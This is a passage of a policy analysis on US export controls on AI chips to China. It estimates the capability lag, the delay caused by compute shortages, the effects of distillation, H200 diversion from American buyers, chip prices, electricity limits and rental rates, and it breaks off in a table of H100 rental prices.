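The most useful public measure of the gap between American and Chinese AI is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into a single scale. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average up to the end of 2025. The gap was always between four and 14 months.

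A lag in months is hard to define because developers release models at irregular intervals and few models have exactly the same score. The commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three ways to do it: comparing the Chinese model with the frontier model that scores just below it, with the one that scores just above it, or with a trend line.

The choice of method makes a large difference to the estimated lag for Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026. It came out more than eight months after GPT-5, which scored slightly less, and five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. A straight line between the two American models gives a lag of about seven months. All three estimates are defensible, so a reported change of two or three months may reflect only a change of method.

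Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed models by four months on average. The highest-scoring open models in the data are Chinese, so this figure roughly measures how far Chinese models lag. The lag looks longer when measured by Epoch AI's scores, which differ by eight points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

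Other measures express the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in spring 2026, even though private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June and called that a record low, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 per cent, also a record low.

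A gap of 2.7 per cent in April and a record low of 6 per cent in June must be on different scales. Percentage gaps also shrink when a test becomes too easy. Two models that score 97 and 94 on an old test might score 60 and 40 on a harder one. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis still ranked two American models highest, with Anthropic's first and OpenAI's second.

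The number of months by which Chinese models lag American ones seems to have held steady or fallen slightly, while the gap in computing power grew. This is probably the best evidence against the claim that the controls slow Chinese AI, but it has two weaknesses. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier data for comparison. The index it uses also mostly scores released models, so it misses any lead American developers have in unreleased ones.

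### How much delay a shortage should cause

A simple formula converts a shortage of computing power into a delay. It uses "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it, so doubling the efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

Suppose that an American and a Chinese developer use the same algorithms, but the American has *k* times as much computing power. The Chinese developer's effective compute grows *g*-fold each year, so after *d* years it has grown by a factor of *g*^*d*. The Chinese developer reaches the American's present level when *g*^*d* = *k*, which gives

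*d* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If China's stock of chips didn't grow at all, its effective computing power would still grow sixfold a year (*g* = 6), and a tenfold deficit would mean a delay of ln 10 / ln 6 years, or about 15 months. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year. If China's stock grew at that rate too, *g* would be 15 and the delay about 10 months.

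China's actual rate lies between the two. Adding 1.4 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to a stock of about three million increases the stock roughly 1.5-fold, which makes *g* about 9.

| Deficit (*k*) | Chinese chip stock constant (*g* = 6) | Growing 1.5-fold a year (*g* = 9) | Growing 2.5-fold a year (*g* = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 6 | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months |
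| 10 | 15 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 14 | 18 months | 14 months | 12 months |

The low estimate of the American lead in usable computing power is sixfold, and the fourteenfold estimate counts only chips that companies own. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of *k*, it is only about half a year longer with a fourteenfold gap than with a sixfold one. This helps explain how Chinese developers can be less than a year behind with a small fraction of American computing power.

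The delay stays constant only if both countries' chip stocks grow at the same rate. America's stock is growing faster, so *k* and the predicted delay both rise. The formula also assumes that both countries devote the same share of their computing power to developing models, and that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones.

The most important assumption is that algorithms spread freely. If American developers kept their discoveries secret and Chinese developers could improve efficiency only threefold a year on their own, the Chinese developers would need about 25 months to make up a tenfold deficit with a constant chip stock, and the Americans would keep pulling ahead in the meantime.

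Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as many operations to train as GPT-5. At *g* = 6, making up that difference should take 16 months, but Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score in less than six. Something other than general algorithmic progress must have helped, unless the compute estimates are badly wrong. They might be, since Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. But even if GPT-5 took half as much compute as estimated, the formula would still give nearly 12 months.

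Training compute doesn't predict the ranking of American models well either. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, took more than seven times as many operations as training GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scored higher when it was released a month later. The size of the final training run is therefore a poor measure of what computing power contributes.

### Computing power for finding better algorithms

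In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the growth of models' capabilities in recent years. Kaplan reported that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

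Critics of the controls can cite the first part. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Those chips would represent less than 4 per cent of the computing power Chinese developers could use at the start of 2026. If a frontier model needs no more than 10²⁶ operations, the controls can't stop a large Chinese company from training one, provided it can gather the chips in one place.

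Supporters of the controls can cite the second part. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, many of which fail, and a developer with more chips can run more of them. A chip shortage could therefore slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise make up for it. How badly this hurts China depends again on how freely algorithms spread. A developer that can read about a method needs fewer experiments than the one that discovered it, although it still has to make the method work in its own models. Research compute therefore probably matters more for taking the lead than for staying six months behind.

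Chinese developers have become good at using few chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from that November, took almost the same number of operations to train. Kimi K2 Thinking scored nearly six points higher. Both companies publish their models, so others can study their methods.

Chinese AI companies make heavy use of quantisation, storing each of a model's parameters in fewer bits so that they can serve the model with far fewer chips. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at 16 bits each, which requires the memory of 25 H100s. At 4 bits it takes up half a terabyte, which requires seven. Kyle Chan said in testimony for a House committee in April 2026 that Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run at 4 bits from the start. Alibaba has also pushed 4-bit versions of Qwen, though Chan noted that some research found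 a loss of quality at very low precision.

Chan says that American companies pursue the same savings, but that Chinese developers focus their research on them, largely out of necessity. The businessman Alvin Graylin told DW that the chip restrictions had forced Chinese developers to be "more creative and efficient".

This weakens the case for the controls only to the extent that the shortage caused the savings. A developer with more chips could use the same methods and get more out of them. To make up for having half the computing power, Chinese developers would need to be twice as efficient as they would have been without the controls, or about five months further ahead at the sixfold rate. They could manage that for a while, but it would get harder to sustain if American companies adopted the same methods.

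### A model built on Chinese chips

Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5, which it released in February 2026, entirely on Chinese chips. If so, China can produce a competitive model without American hardware, though Z.ai might have built a better model, or finished it sooner, with Nvidia's chips.

GLM-5 scored 146.6 on Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released six days earlier, scored 155.3. OpenAI's o3 had slightly exceeded GLM-5's score ten months before. By the same measure, Kimi K2.5, the best Chinese model of the time, was less than six months behind GPT-5, a smaller lag than GLM-5's. But the difference between the two Chinese models' scores is well within the margin of error, and two companies' models can differ for many reasons besides their chips.

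One successful training run also does not show that Z.ai had enough chips to develop the model comfortably or serve it to many users. The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that its chip supply was still fragile, because a rule about American chips in other countries would not threaten its schedule if Chinese chips could meet all its needs.

### Learning from American models

Distillation is another way to save computing power. A developer sends questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and uses the answers to train its own model, the student. The teacher's developer has already paid for the training and research behind those answers. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because an American model has to answer a difficult question only once, and a Chinese team can then reuse the answer.

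Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model, can use small amounts of data. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to train a version of Qwen further. But the student model must already be capable, distillation can't pass on everything the teacher can do, and training and serving the student still takes chips.

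Distillation might explain why Kimi K2.5 caught up faster than the formula predicts, though there is little direct evidence about that model. CTV News reports that American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling K2.5's successor, Kimi K3, from Anthropic's Fable 5. BIS is also investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies obtained American chips illegally. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

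The reported delay to GLM-5.5 is better evidence than either opinion. A person familiar with the matter said that stronger safeguards on American models had delayed Z.ai, which implies that the company had been relying on those models to a meaningful degree. Blocking distillation therefore makes a chip shortage more damaging, because developers lose one of their substitutes for computing power.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate China's home-grown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, such as distilled data and smuggled chips. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. The same division helps with export controls. A developer that relies on distillation can stay close behind the leader with few chips, but it has no teacher for abilities that the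 leader lacks. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that China could take the lead with the computing power it has.

### Comparing China with and without the controls

The delay formula can also estimate the controls' effect if *k* is the computing power China would have had without them, divided by what it has now.

Based on the earlier estimates, Chinese developers may be able to use about 4.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and without the controls Chinese companies might have bought another 2 million to 5.8 million that year. That makes *k* between 1.4 and 2.3. With *g* between 6 and 9, the delay is roughly two to six months.

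This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It would be higher if it counted the purchases China missed before 2026 and the chips China could have made with better machines. It would be lower if it accounted for Beijing's own refusal to admit the H200 and for any smuggled or rented chips that legal purchases would have replaced. If the shortage also cuts research, the delay could be longer and grow each year. The test with Kimi K2.5 suggests a shorter delay, since Chinese developers caught up much faster than the formula predicts.

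Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without export controls, but the November rule offers a partial experiment. It should affect start-ups that rent chips abroad more than companies with their own data centres in China. If Moonshot's models fall behind Tencent's and Alibaba's over the next year, and the change follows each company's loss of rented chips, that would be good evidence that computing power determines how fast Chinese AI improves. Researchers would need to score all the models on the same tests. They would also need to record how much each company distilled from American models, because American safeguards against distillation tightened at about the same time.

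Measuring the effect of the controls would also require tracking deployment separately from test results, through subscription limits, prices and the number of tokens each company serves. Chinese models could stay six months behind American ones on every test while far fewer people could use them than without the controls.

Moonshot's next release will provide early evidence. The company launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, so at its usual interval it would release K4 around January 2027. A release in the second half of 2027 would fit the reported forecast, provided Moonshot did lose its chips abroad.

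## When a chip made for China means fewer chips for American buyers

Withholding a chip from China helps American companies only if they get that chip, or another made from the same parts, instead. In a March 2026 report, IFP examined whether this happens with the H200 and described two kinds of diversion. Nvidia could sell China existing chips that an American customer would otherwise have bought. Or it could make new chips for China with factory capacity that would otherwise have produced equal or better chips for Americans.

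BIS's January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that neither will happen, but it gives no method for checking. IFP proposed a method and, using public information, found weak evidence that selling chips already in stock would deprive American buyers and strong evidence that making new ones for China would.

### The unsold H200s

Selling China an H200 that nobody else wants doesn't leave American buyers with fewer chips. In late 2025 Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200s, while customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwells. Worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 together fell from a peak of 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later, and to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

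But the H200s already in data centres were fully booked, and rental prices were rising. The purchase price may be part of the reason few companies wanted to buy H200s, even though they wanted to use them. Nvidia was reportedly offering the chip to China for about $27,000, while online sellers in the United States asked $30,000 to $34,000 and some customers could get it for as little as $17,000 to $19,000. A small American company might have been glad to pay the Chinese price, but a large cloud provider would have seen it as a markup.

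IFP counts a sale from stock as a diversion if even one American customer would have bought the chip at the price offered to China. This test is strict, and it is little help in estimating how many chips were diverted, because one willing buyer is evidence that one chip was diverted, not 700,000. BIS could find out how many buyers there were by asking Nvidia for its orders and prices, which are private.

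The unsold H200s may also reflect a shortage of places to put chips. A data centre's electricity supply is limited, so an operator with enough electricity for one more server has good reason to wait for a more powerful Blackwell. If that is why the H200s didn't sell, exporting them would deprive American buyers of very little, even during a severe chip shortage.

### Identical parts and shared equipment

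According to IFP, producing new chips for China means fewer chips for American buyers only if the Chinese order needs at least one of the same inputs as chips for Americans, that input is scarce, and it would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.

Chips can compete for inputs in two ways. In "unit rivalry", they use the same part. The H200 and B200 both take eight-layer stacks of HBM3e, the memory generation before HBM4, so each stack used in an H200 is one fewer for B200s. In "capacity rivalry", they use different parts that factories make on largely the same equipment (roughly 70 per cent or more). For example, a chip designed for eight-layer stacks can't use 12-layer ones, but memory makers produce both on the same lines.

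| Input | What the H200 uses | Chips that use the identical part | Chips that share the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafer | Nvidia's custom 4-nanometre process | None of the leading newer chips | Blackwell, Rubin, Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 |
| Memory | Six eight-layer HBM3e stacks | B200, TPU v7, AMD's MI325X | Chips with 12-layer HBM3e or with HBM4, including Rubin |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S, which mounts the parts on a single slab of silicon | TPU v7, AMD's MI355X | Blackwell and Rubin, which use a variant called CoWoS-L |

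Unit rivalry takes effect faster than capacity rivalry. Nvidia can move its own memory stacks from the B200 to the H200 without asking any supplier to change what it makes, whereas capacity rivalry requires TSMC or the memory makers to change their production plans. Memory makers negotiate with customers six to 12 months in advance, and TSMC discusses its most advanced processes with customers two or three years before production. A short run of H200s might therefore delay some B200s within months but barely affect Rubin. A long run could affect Rubin too, because TSMC is converting 4-nanometre lines to the 3-nanometre process that Rubin needs, and steady H200 orders would slow the conversion.

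Who loses out depends on where Nvidia finds the capacity at TSMC. If it uses capacity it has already booked, its Blackwell and Rubin customers, who include every major American cloud provider and AI developer, have to wait. If it books more, other companies may get less. Google could receive fewer TPUs, which would also affect Anthropic and others that rent them. TSMC also makes phone processors on the same lines. If Apple lost capacity, iPhone buyers would lose out, and AI deployment would be no more expensive.

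### How scarce the parts are

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times what the company could supply. Some customers reportedly offered twice the normal price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* attributes part of this demand to AI chips, since all the main families are moving in 2026 to the 3-nanometre process, which was previously used mostly for phones and other consumer electronics. The H200 doesn't use 3-nanometre wafers, so making it limits their supply only by occupying equipment that TSMC could convert to 3-nanometre production.

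The memory shortage affects the H200 more directly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had all sold their 2026 HBM output in advance, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand. IFP also cites reports that Nvidia dropped plans for new gaming chips in 2026 and expected to make up to 40 per cent fewer of some existing ones, to free memory for AI chips. Samsung planned to expand its HBM capacity by nearly half during the year, but it has only about a fifth of the market, and most of the new capacity was for HBM4.

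The evidence on packaging is weaker. TSMC described its CoWoS packaging lines as sold out into 2026 and reportedly couldn't give Google all the capacity it wanted. Nvidia had booked more than half of the year's expected output. But industry sources said that the American company Amkor was handling most of the packaging of H200s for China, which would leave more of TSMC's lines free for other chips.

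Most of these statements date from before April 2026, but the shortage has lasted. *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia could fill only about 70 per cent of customer demand. That month Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said she expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least the company's 2028 financial year, which ends in January 2028 (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist*, 2026). Nvidia's commitments to buy memory had reached $160 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*). A company would be unlikely to commit that much in advance if memory were easy to buy as needed.

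TSMC told investors in October that supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. But 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports Wei saying that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would grow or shrink.

Chip companies have an interest in telling investors that demand exceeds supply. TSMC's statements are still somewhat credible because it is spending $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, largely on new capacity, and would have idle factories if it had misjudged demand.

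### The switch to Rubin

Nvidia increased H200 production around the start of 2026 and had made about 250,000 more by early March. On 5 March the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved that TSMC capacity to its Rubin chips. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. IFP treats the switch as direct evidence that H200s for China use capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers, and concludes that the 250,000 H200s already made had probably displaced better chips.

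If the report is right, it shows what Nvidia does with spare capacity when it doesn't expect Chinese sales, but it is weaker evidence of how many extra Rubins Americans received. Rubin can't use the H200's wafers or memory, and it needs different packaging, so TSMC would have had to convert some equipment. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in mid-March that the company was restarting H200 production after getting approvals from China. In such a short time, Nvidia probably changed its future orders at TSMC more than it changed what the factories were making.

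Nvidia decided to restart H200 production while Blackwell and Rubin customers were still waiting, so it doesn't always put American orders first. Unless it had found spare capacity elsewhere, those customers would have had to wait longer.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia has denied that sales to China reduce American supply, but its clearest denial was about a different chip, the H20. In 2025, when Congress was considering a bill to give American buyers first refusal on advanced chips, the company wrote that "selling H20 has no impact on our ability to supply other Nvidia products." Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* also quotes a spokesperson who said the bill tried to solve a problem that didn't exist.

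The denial would be true of chips that Nvidia had already made and couldn't sell elsewhere, but it is much harder to defend for new ones. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund pointed out that the chips for China and the chips for American buyers had the same components and came from the same factories, so Nvidia could in theory make Blackwells instead of H20s.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies went further, arguing that Nvidia has had more willing buyers than chips since 2022, so every chip it would have sold to China without the controls would have meant one fewer for another customer. This assumes that Nvidia and TSMC would not have added capacity to serve China. That is reasonable over a few months but doubtful over four years, since Nvidia could have ordered more in 2022 if it had expected to keep its Chinese customers.

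The policy analyst Paul Triolo questioned whether there was a shortage of new chips. He wrote that long waits could be normal for such complex products, and that fully booked cloud services don't prove that Nvidia can't supply more chips. Nvidia also distinguished between booked cloud services and chip supply after Huang said that "everything is sold out". Triolo's point was fair for the H200 in 2025, when 700,000 were unsold, but it doesn't fit Nvidia's statement in August 2026 that it could meet only about 70 per cent of demand.

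Few American AI companies say publicly how long they wait for chips. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that they fear Nvidia would move them to the back of the line if they did.

### How much America loses for each H200

IFP calculates the trade-off by assuming that HBM3e is the scarcest input and that its supply is fixed. An H200 uses six stacks and a B200 uses eight, so each H200 displaces 0.75 of a B200. In eight-bit calculations, a B200 reaches about 4,500 teraflops (trillions of operations a second) and an H200 about 1,979. America therefore loses 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 teraflops for every 1,979 that China gains, a ratio of 1.7.

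IFP estimates that the January rule would allow China at most about a million H200s. Making that many would displace 750,000 B200s, equal to about 1.7 million H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. American companies would notice the loss, but it wouldn't explain most of a shortage in which Nvidia can't meet 30 per cent of demand.

The ratio of 1.7 is an upper limit for the B200, because it holds only if every displaced chip would have gone to an American data centre. About 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If the same share of the displaced chips would have gone there, the ratio falls to 1.7 × 0.75, or about 1.3.

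It also assumes that every memory stack in an H200 would otherwise have gone into a B200. Some might have gone into other products, and suppliers might have made some of them only because of the Chinese order. If *d* is the share of inputs that the H200s really take from better chips, and *u* is the share of those chips that would have gone to the United States, then

American loss ÷ Chinese gain = 1.7 × *d* × *u*.

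| Inputs truly displaced (*d*) | All displaced chips bound for America | 75% bound for America |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If all the displaced chips would have gone to American buyers, America loses more computing power than China gains only when *d* is above about 59 per cent. If 75 per cent of them would have gone to American buyers, the threshold rises to about 78 per cent. Below these thresholds, America still loses computing power, but less than China gains.

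The result also depends on which input is scarcest. A B200 contains two large processor dies and an H200 contains one of similar size, so if wafers were the limit, each H200 would displace half a B200, or 2,250 teraflops. The ratio would then be only about 1.1, or below one with a 75 per cent American share. Evidence from early 2026 supports IFP's choice of memory as the scarcest input, since the worst wafer shortage was in a process that neither chip uses.

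Counting stacks can exaggerate the loss for some other chips. IFP estimates that for each H200 made for China, America loses nearly twice as much computing power in Trainium3 production as China gains. But the H200 uses eight-layer stacks and the Trainium3 uses 12-layer ones, so six H200 stacks contain as many layers as four Trainium3 stacks. If memory makers are short of layers, the ratio falls from nearly 2 to about 1.3. The original figure is closer if the bottleneck is a later step that takes about as long for an eight-layer stack as for a 12-layer one.

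In all these ratios, a chip counts as China's gain once Nvidia has exported it. The H200s held up in Hong Kong in November 2026 were not yet giving mainland developers any computing power. It isn't clear how many came from Nvidia's old stock. If Nvidia made any of them in 2026, American customers probably lost out on better chips, while China got almost nothing from those H200s.

### What happens to the price

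Losing Chinese buyers should make chips cheaper for everyone else, by an amount that depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, *ε*, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply, *η*, is the percentage by which producers increase output in response to the same rise.

Suppose that demand is proportional to *p*^(−*ε*) and supply to *p*^*η*, where *p* is the price. In a balanced market the two are equal. If a share *s* of demand then leaves, demand at any given price is multiplied by (1 − *s*), and the market balances again when

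new price ÷ old price = (1 − *s*)^(1/(*ε* + *η*)).

For a small *s*, the price falls by roughly *s* ÷ (*ε* + *η*). If 10 per cent of demand leaves and the elasticities are 0.5 for demand and 0.1 for supply, the price falls by 0.10 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 per cent. The exact formula gives 16 per cent.

Chinese demand could plausibly equal ten per cent of Nvidia's data centre sales. TechInsights estimated in December 2025 that China would spend $40 billion to $50 billion on H200s if supply were unlimited. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), or about $430 billion a year at that rate. China's spending would be roughly a tenth of that if TechInsights' figure covers one year. The share would be smaller if the market included Google's and Amazon's chips, and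 larger if China could also buy Blackwells.

The elasticities are much less certain. The values of 0.5 and 0.1 are only illustrative, and IFP describes supply in 2026 as almost completely inelastic without estimating a number. The elasticities also determine what share of the chips China buys would otherwise have gone to other customers. Chinese orders raise the price, so other customers buy less and producers make more. That share is *ε* ÷ (*ε* + *η*), the *d* in the earlier formula.

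| Demand elasticity (*ε*) | Supply elasticity (*η*) | Price fall if 10% of demand leaves | Share of China's inputs taken from other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 7% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 6% | 94% |

With a demand elasticity of 0.5, America loses more computing power than China gains as long as the supply elasticity is below about 0.35. That threshold falls to about 0.14 if only 75 per cent of the displaced chips were bound for America. The last row of the table shows that a large diversion can occur with only a small effect on price. If buyers are very sensitive to price, even a modest increase will lead many of them not to buy.

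Supply can't respond much within a year. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by about 5 to 9 per cent a year. The company has added another 3-nanometre factory to its plans for Tainan, Taiwan, but Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026) reports that the factory won't begin mass production until the first half of 2028. TSMC has brought forward production at its second Arizona factory, but only to the third quarter of 2027.

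Supply is more flexible over two or three years. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter of 2026. In November NVIDIA (2026) announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to make more substrates, the boards on which finished chips sit, partly by expanding production at existing factories. Nvidia also raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next financial year from 70 to 75 per cent, partly because it expected more supply.

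Supply is elastic only if an extra order from China would make suppliers expand faster than they already plan to, and rapid growth alone doesn't show that it would. TSMC says chipmaking equipment is also in short supply, so more money from Chinese customers might not get a factory finished any sooner. That could change by 2028, and a long-term Chinese contract signed now might pay for capacity that nobody would otherwise build.

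The formula also assumes that the price rises or falls until supply meets demand, but Nvidia doesn't sell its chips that way. According to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a partial Chinese transcript of Nvidia's November earnings call, the company charges uniform prices and gives priority to customers whose data centres and funding are ready. With only 70 per cent of demand met, extra Chinese orders would mainly mean longer waits for American buyers. If those orders added a tenth to current demand and Nvidia treated every customer alike, it could fill 64 per cent of demand instead of 70. Nvidia's list price might not change, but rental rates adjust more freely, so the price effect is more likely to appear there.

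### Chips or electricity

Extra chips make American deployment cheaper only if companies have the electricity to run them. *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in November that electricity had replaced chips as the main bottleneck for American AI. It cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and fall 70 gigawatts short. Gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear power at the data centres would reduce the shortfall to 33 gigawatts.

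Other reports also describe severe shortages. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reports that data centres' demand for power is growing by 19 per cent a year and the grid by 2 per cent. Some companies are converting old aircraft engines into generators because they can't get enough gas turbines. After regulators blocked permits for a gas pipeline to a large data centre in New Mexico, Oracle warned the developer in September that it would delay payments if the site didn't open on time in 2028.

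Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that America has enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to data centres. New connections would therefore help more than new power stations. But whether the problem is generation or delivery, a company can't use its chips if its servers have no power.

TSMC disagrees that power has become the main limit. Before deciding how much capacity to build, it looks at its customers' finances, construction and electricity supply, and it has sent a team to the United States to check on power and data centres. In October it told investors that demand for chips still exceeded supply even after accounting for these factors. 박 reports that TSMC was responding to investors' fears of a slowdown, so it had a reason to sound confident. But it also has more at stake than most forecasters if the chips it makes end up in storage.

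Electricity can hold back many companies while chips still limit the industry as a whole. Nvidia gives priority to customers whose data centres are ready, which suggests that some customers' aren't. As long as the prepared customers can take every chip Nvidia makes, another Blackwell chip adds to America's computing power. Nvidia says its chips are in full use at every cloud provider it supplies, but that would be true whether chips or electricity were in short supply. Better evidence would be a count of new chips waiting for electricity and of powered buildings waiting for chips.

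Nvidia seems to expect a lack of sites to limit its sales. It told investors in November that its customer financing would focus on land, power and buildings. The 70-gigawatt shortfall is forecast for 2028, by which time several new chip factories should be open. Chips are probably still the tighter limit overall in late 2026, but electricity may well be the tighter one by 2028.

If power becomes the main limit on American data centres, the argument that making chips for China leaves fewer for American buyers becomes much weaker. A B200 that Nvidia makes instead of an H200 for China would either wait in storage, go to another country or replace an older chip in an American data centre. Replacing an older chip would still help, because newer chips do more work per watt, but it would help less than adding one. An American company could also install the B200 abroad and use it to serve customers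 at home. If power is scarce, the 75 per cent figure would overstate the American share of additional chips, because it describes where chips have gone so far.

The controls would then do little to lower the cost of American deployment. Cloud providers could keep charging high prices even with plenty of chips for sale, because customers would also be paying for scarce buildings and grid connections.

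The 750,000 B200s displaced by a million H200s would need fairly little power by the industry's standards. They would draw about 0.9 gigawatts if each used as much power as an H100, and B200s use somewhat more. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is expected to draw 1.2 gigawatts, so American companies would need roughly one more site of that size to run the displaced chips.

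## What rental prices of older chips reveal

Rental rates are a better guide to scarcity than Nvidia's list prices, because many companies rent out the same chip and can change what they charge. The rates for older chips are especially informative, since they should normally only fall.

### Why an old chip should get cheaper

A company that rents a chip to serve a model is really paying for tokens, so the most it will pay for an old chip depends on what the same tokens would cost on a new one. If *r* is the hourly rent and *q* is the number of tokens a chip produces each second, a renter who can get either chip will pay no more for the old one than

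*r*(old) = *r*(new) × *q*(old) ÷ *q*(new).

The investment newsletter temple8capital, in *The Architecture of the Future*, puts the H100's output at about 3,000 tokens a second and the B200's at about 12,305 when using 4-bit numbers. On those figures, an H100 is worth 24 per cent of a B200, or 98 cents an hour when the B200 rents for $4. Each new generation therefore lowers the rental price of the previous one.

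The rent can fall far because the owner has already paid for the chip and gains by renting it out at any rate above its running costs. An H100 accounts for about 1.25 kilowatts of a server's power draw, which would cost 12 or 13 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

The formula stops working when renters can't get the new chip. They then compete for the old one, and its rent can rise until some of them give up. The old chip's rent can also rise because a higher *r*(new) makes it worth more. In both cases computing power in general has become scarcer, but the rent doesn't show why. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), H100s can also still offer the best value for some training, so an H100 is worth more for that work than its token output suggests.

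### Who rents, and for how long

Two kinds of company rent out most AI chips. "Hyperscalers" are the giant general cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. "Neoclouds", such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. SemiAnalysis divides their chip rentals into three markets by contract length.

Short-term rentals last less than three months and include spot and on-demand use. Much of this capacity is left over from longer contracts. A provider usually keeps its on-demand price fixed until all its chips are in use or too many are idle, so the price can stay flat for months and then change suddenly. The share of chips in use is a better sign of demand in this market than the price.

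AI start-ups, smaller model developers and other businesses rent chips on contracts of three months to three years. The largest developers also turn to this market when their own capacity runs out, so SemiAnalysis considers the one-year rate the most sensitive indicator of a shortage.

Large AI developers account for most contracts of four or five years. A single deal may cover a cluster drawing 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300s (B300s sold in linked racks). Neoclouds like these deals because they can borrow against the promised income. A hyperscaler often signs the contract and passes the computing power on to the developer, so the lender relies on the hyperscaler's credit instead of the developer's.

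A rise in the one-year rate affects American companies unevenly. A developer with a five-year contract keeps paying the old price, while a start-up whose contract has just expired pays the new one. The one-year rate measures the cost of expanding deployment, which can differ greatly from what the average chip user pays.

### The fall to October 2025 and the rise after it

The longest public record of rental prices covers the H100. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the 25th-to-75th-percentile range for one-year contracts and a composite of short-term and contract prices.

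| Period | One-year contract, per hour | Composite, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | No figure |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
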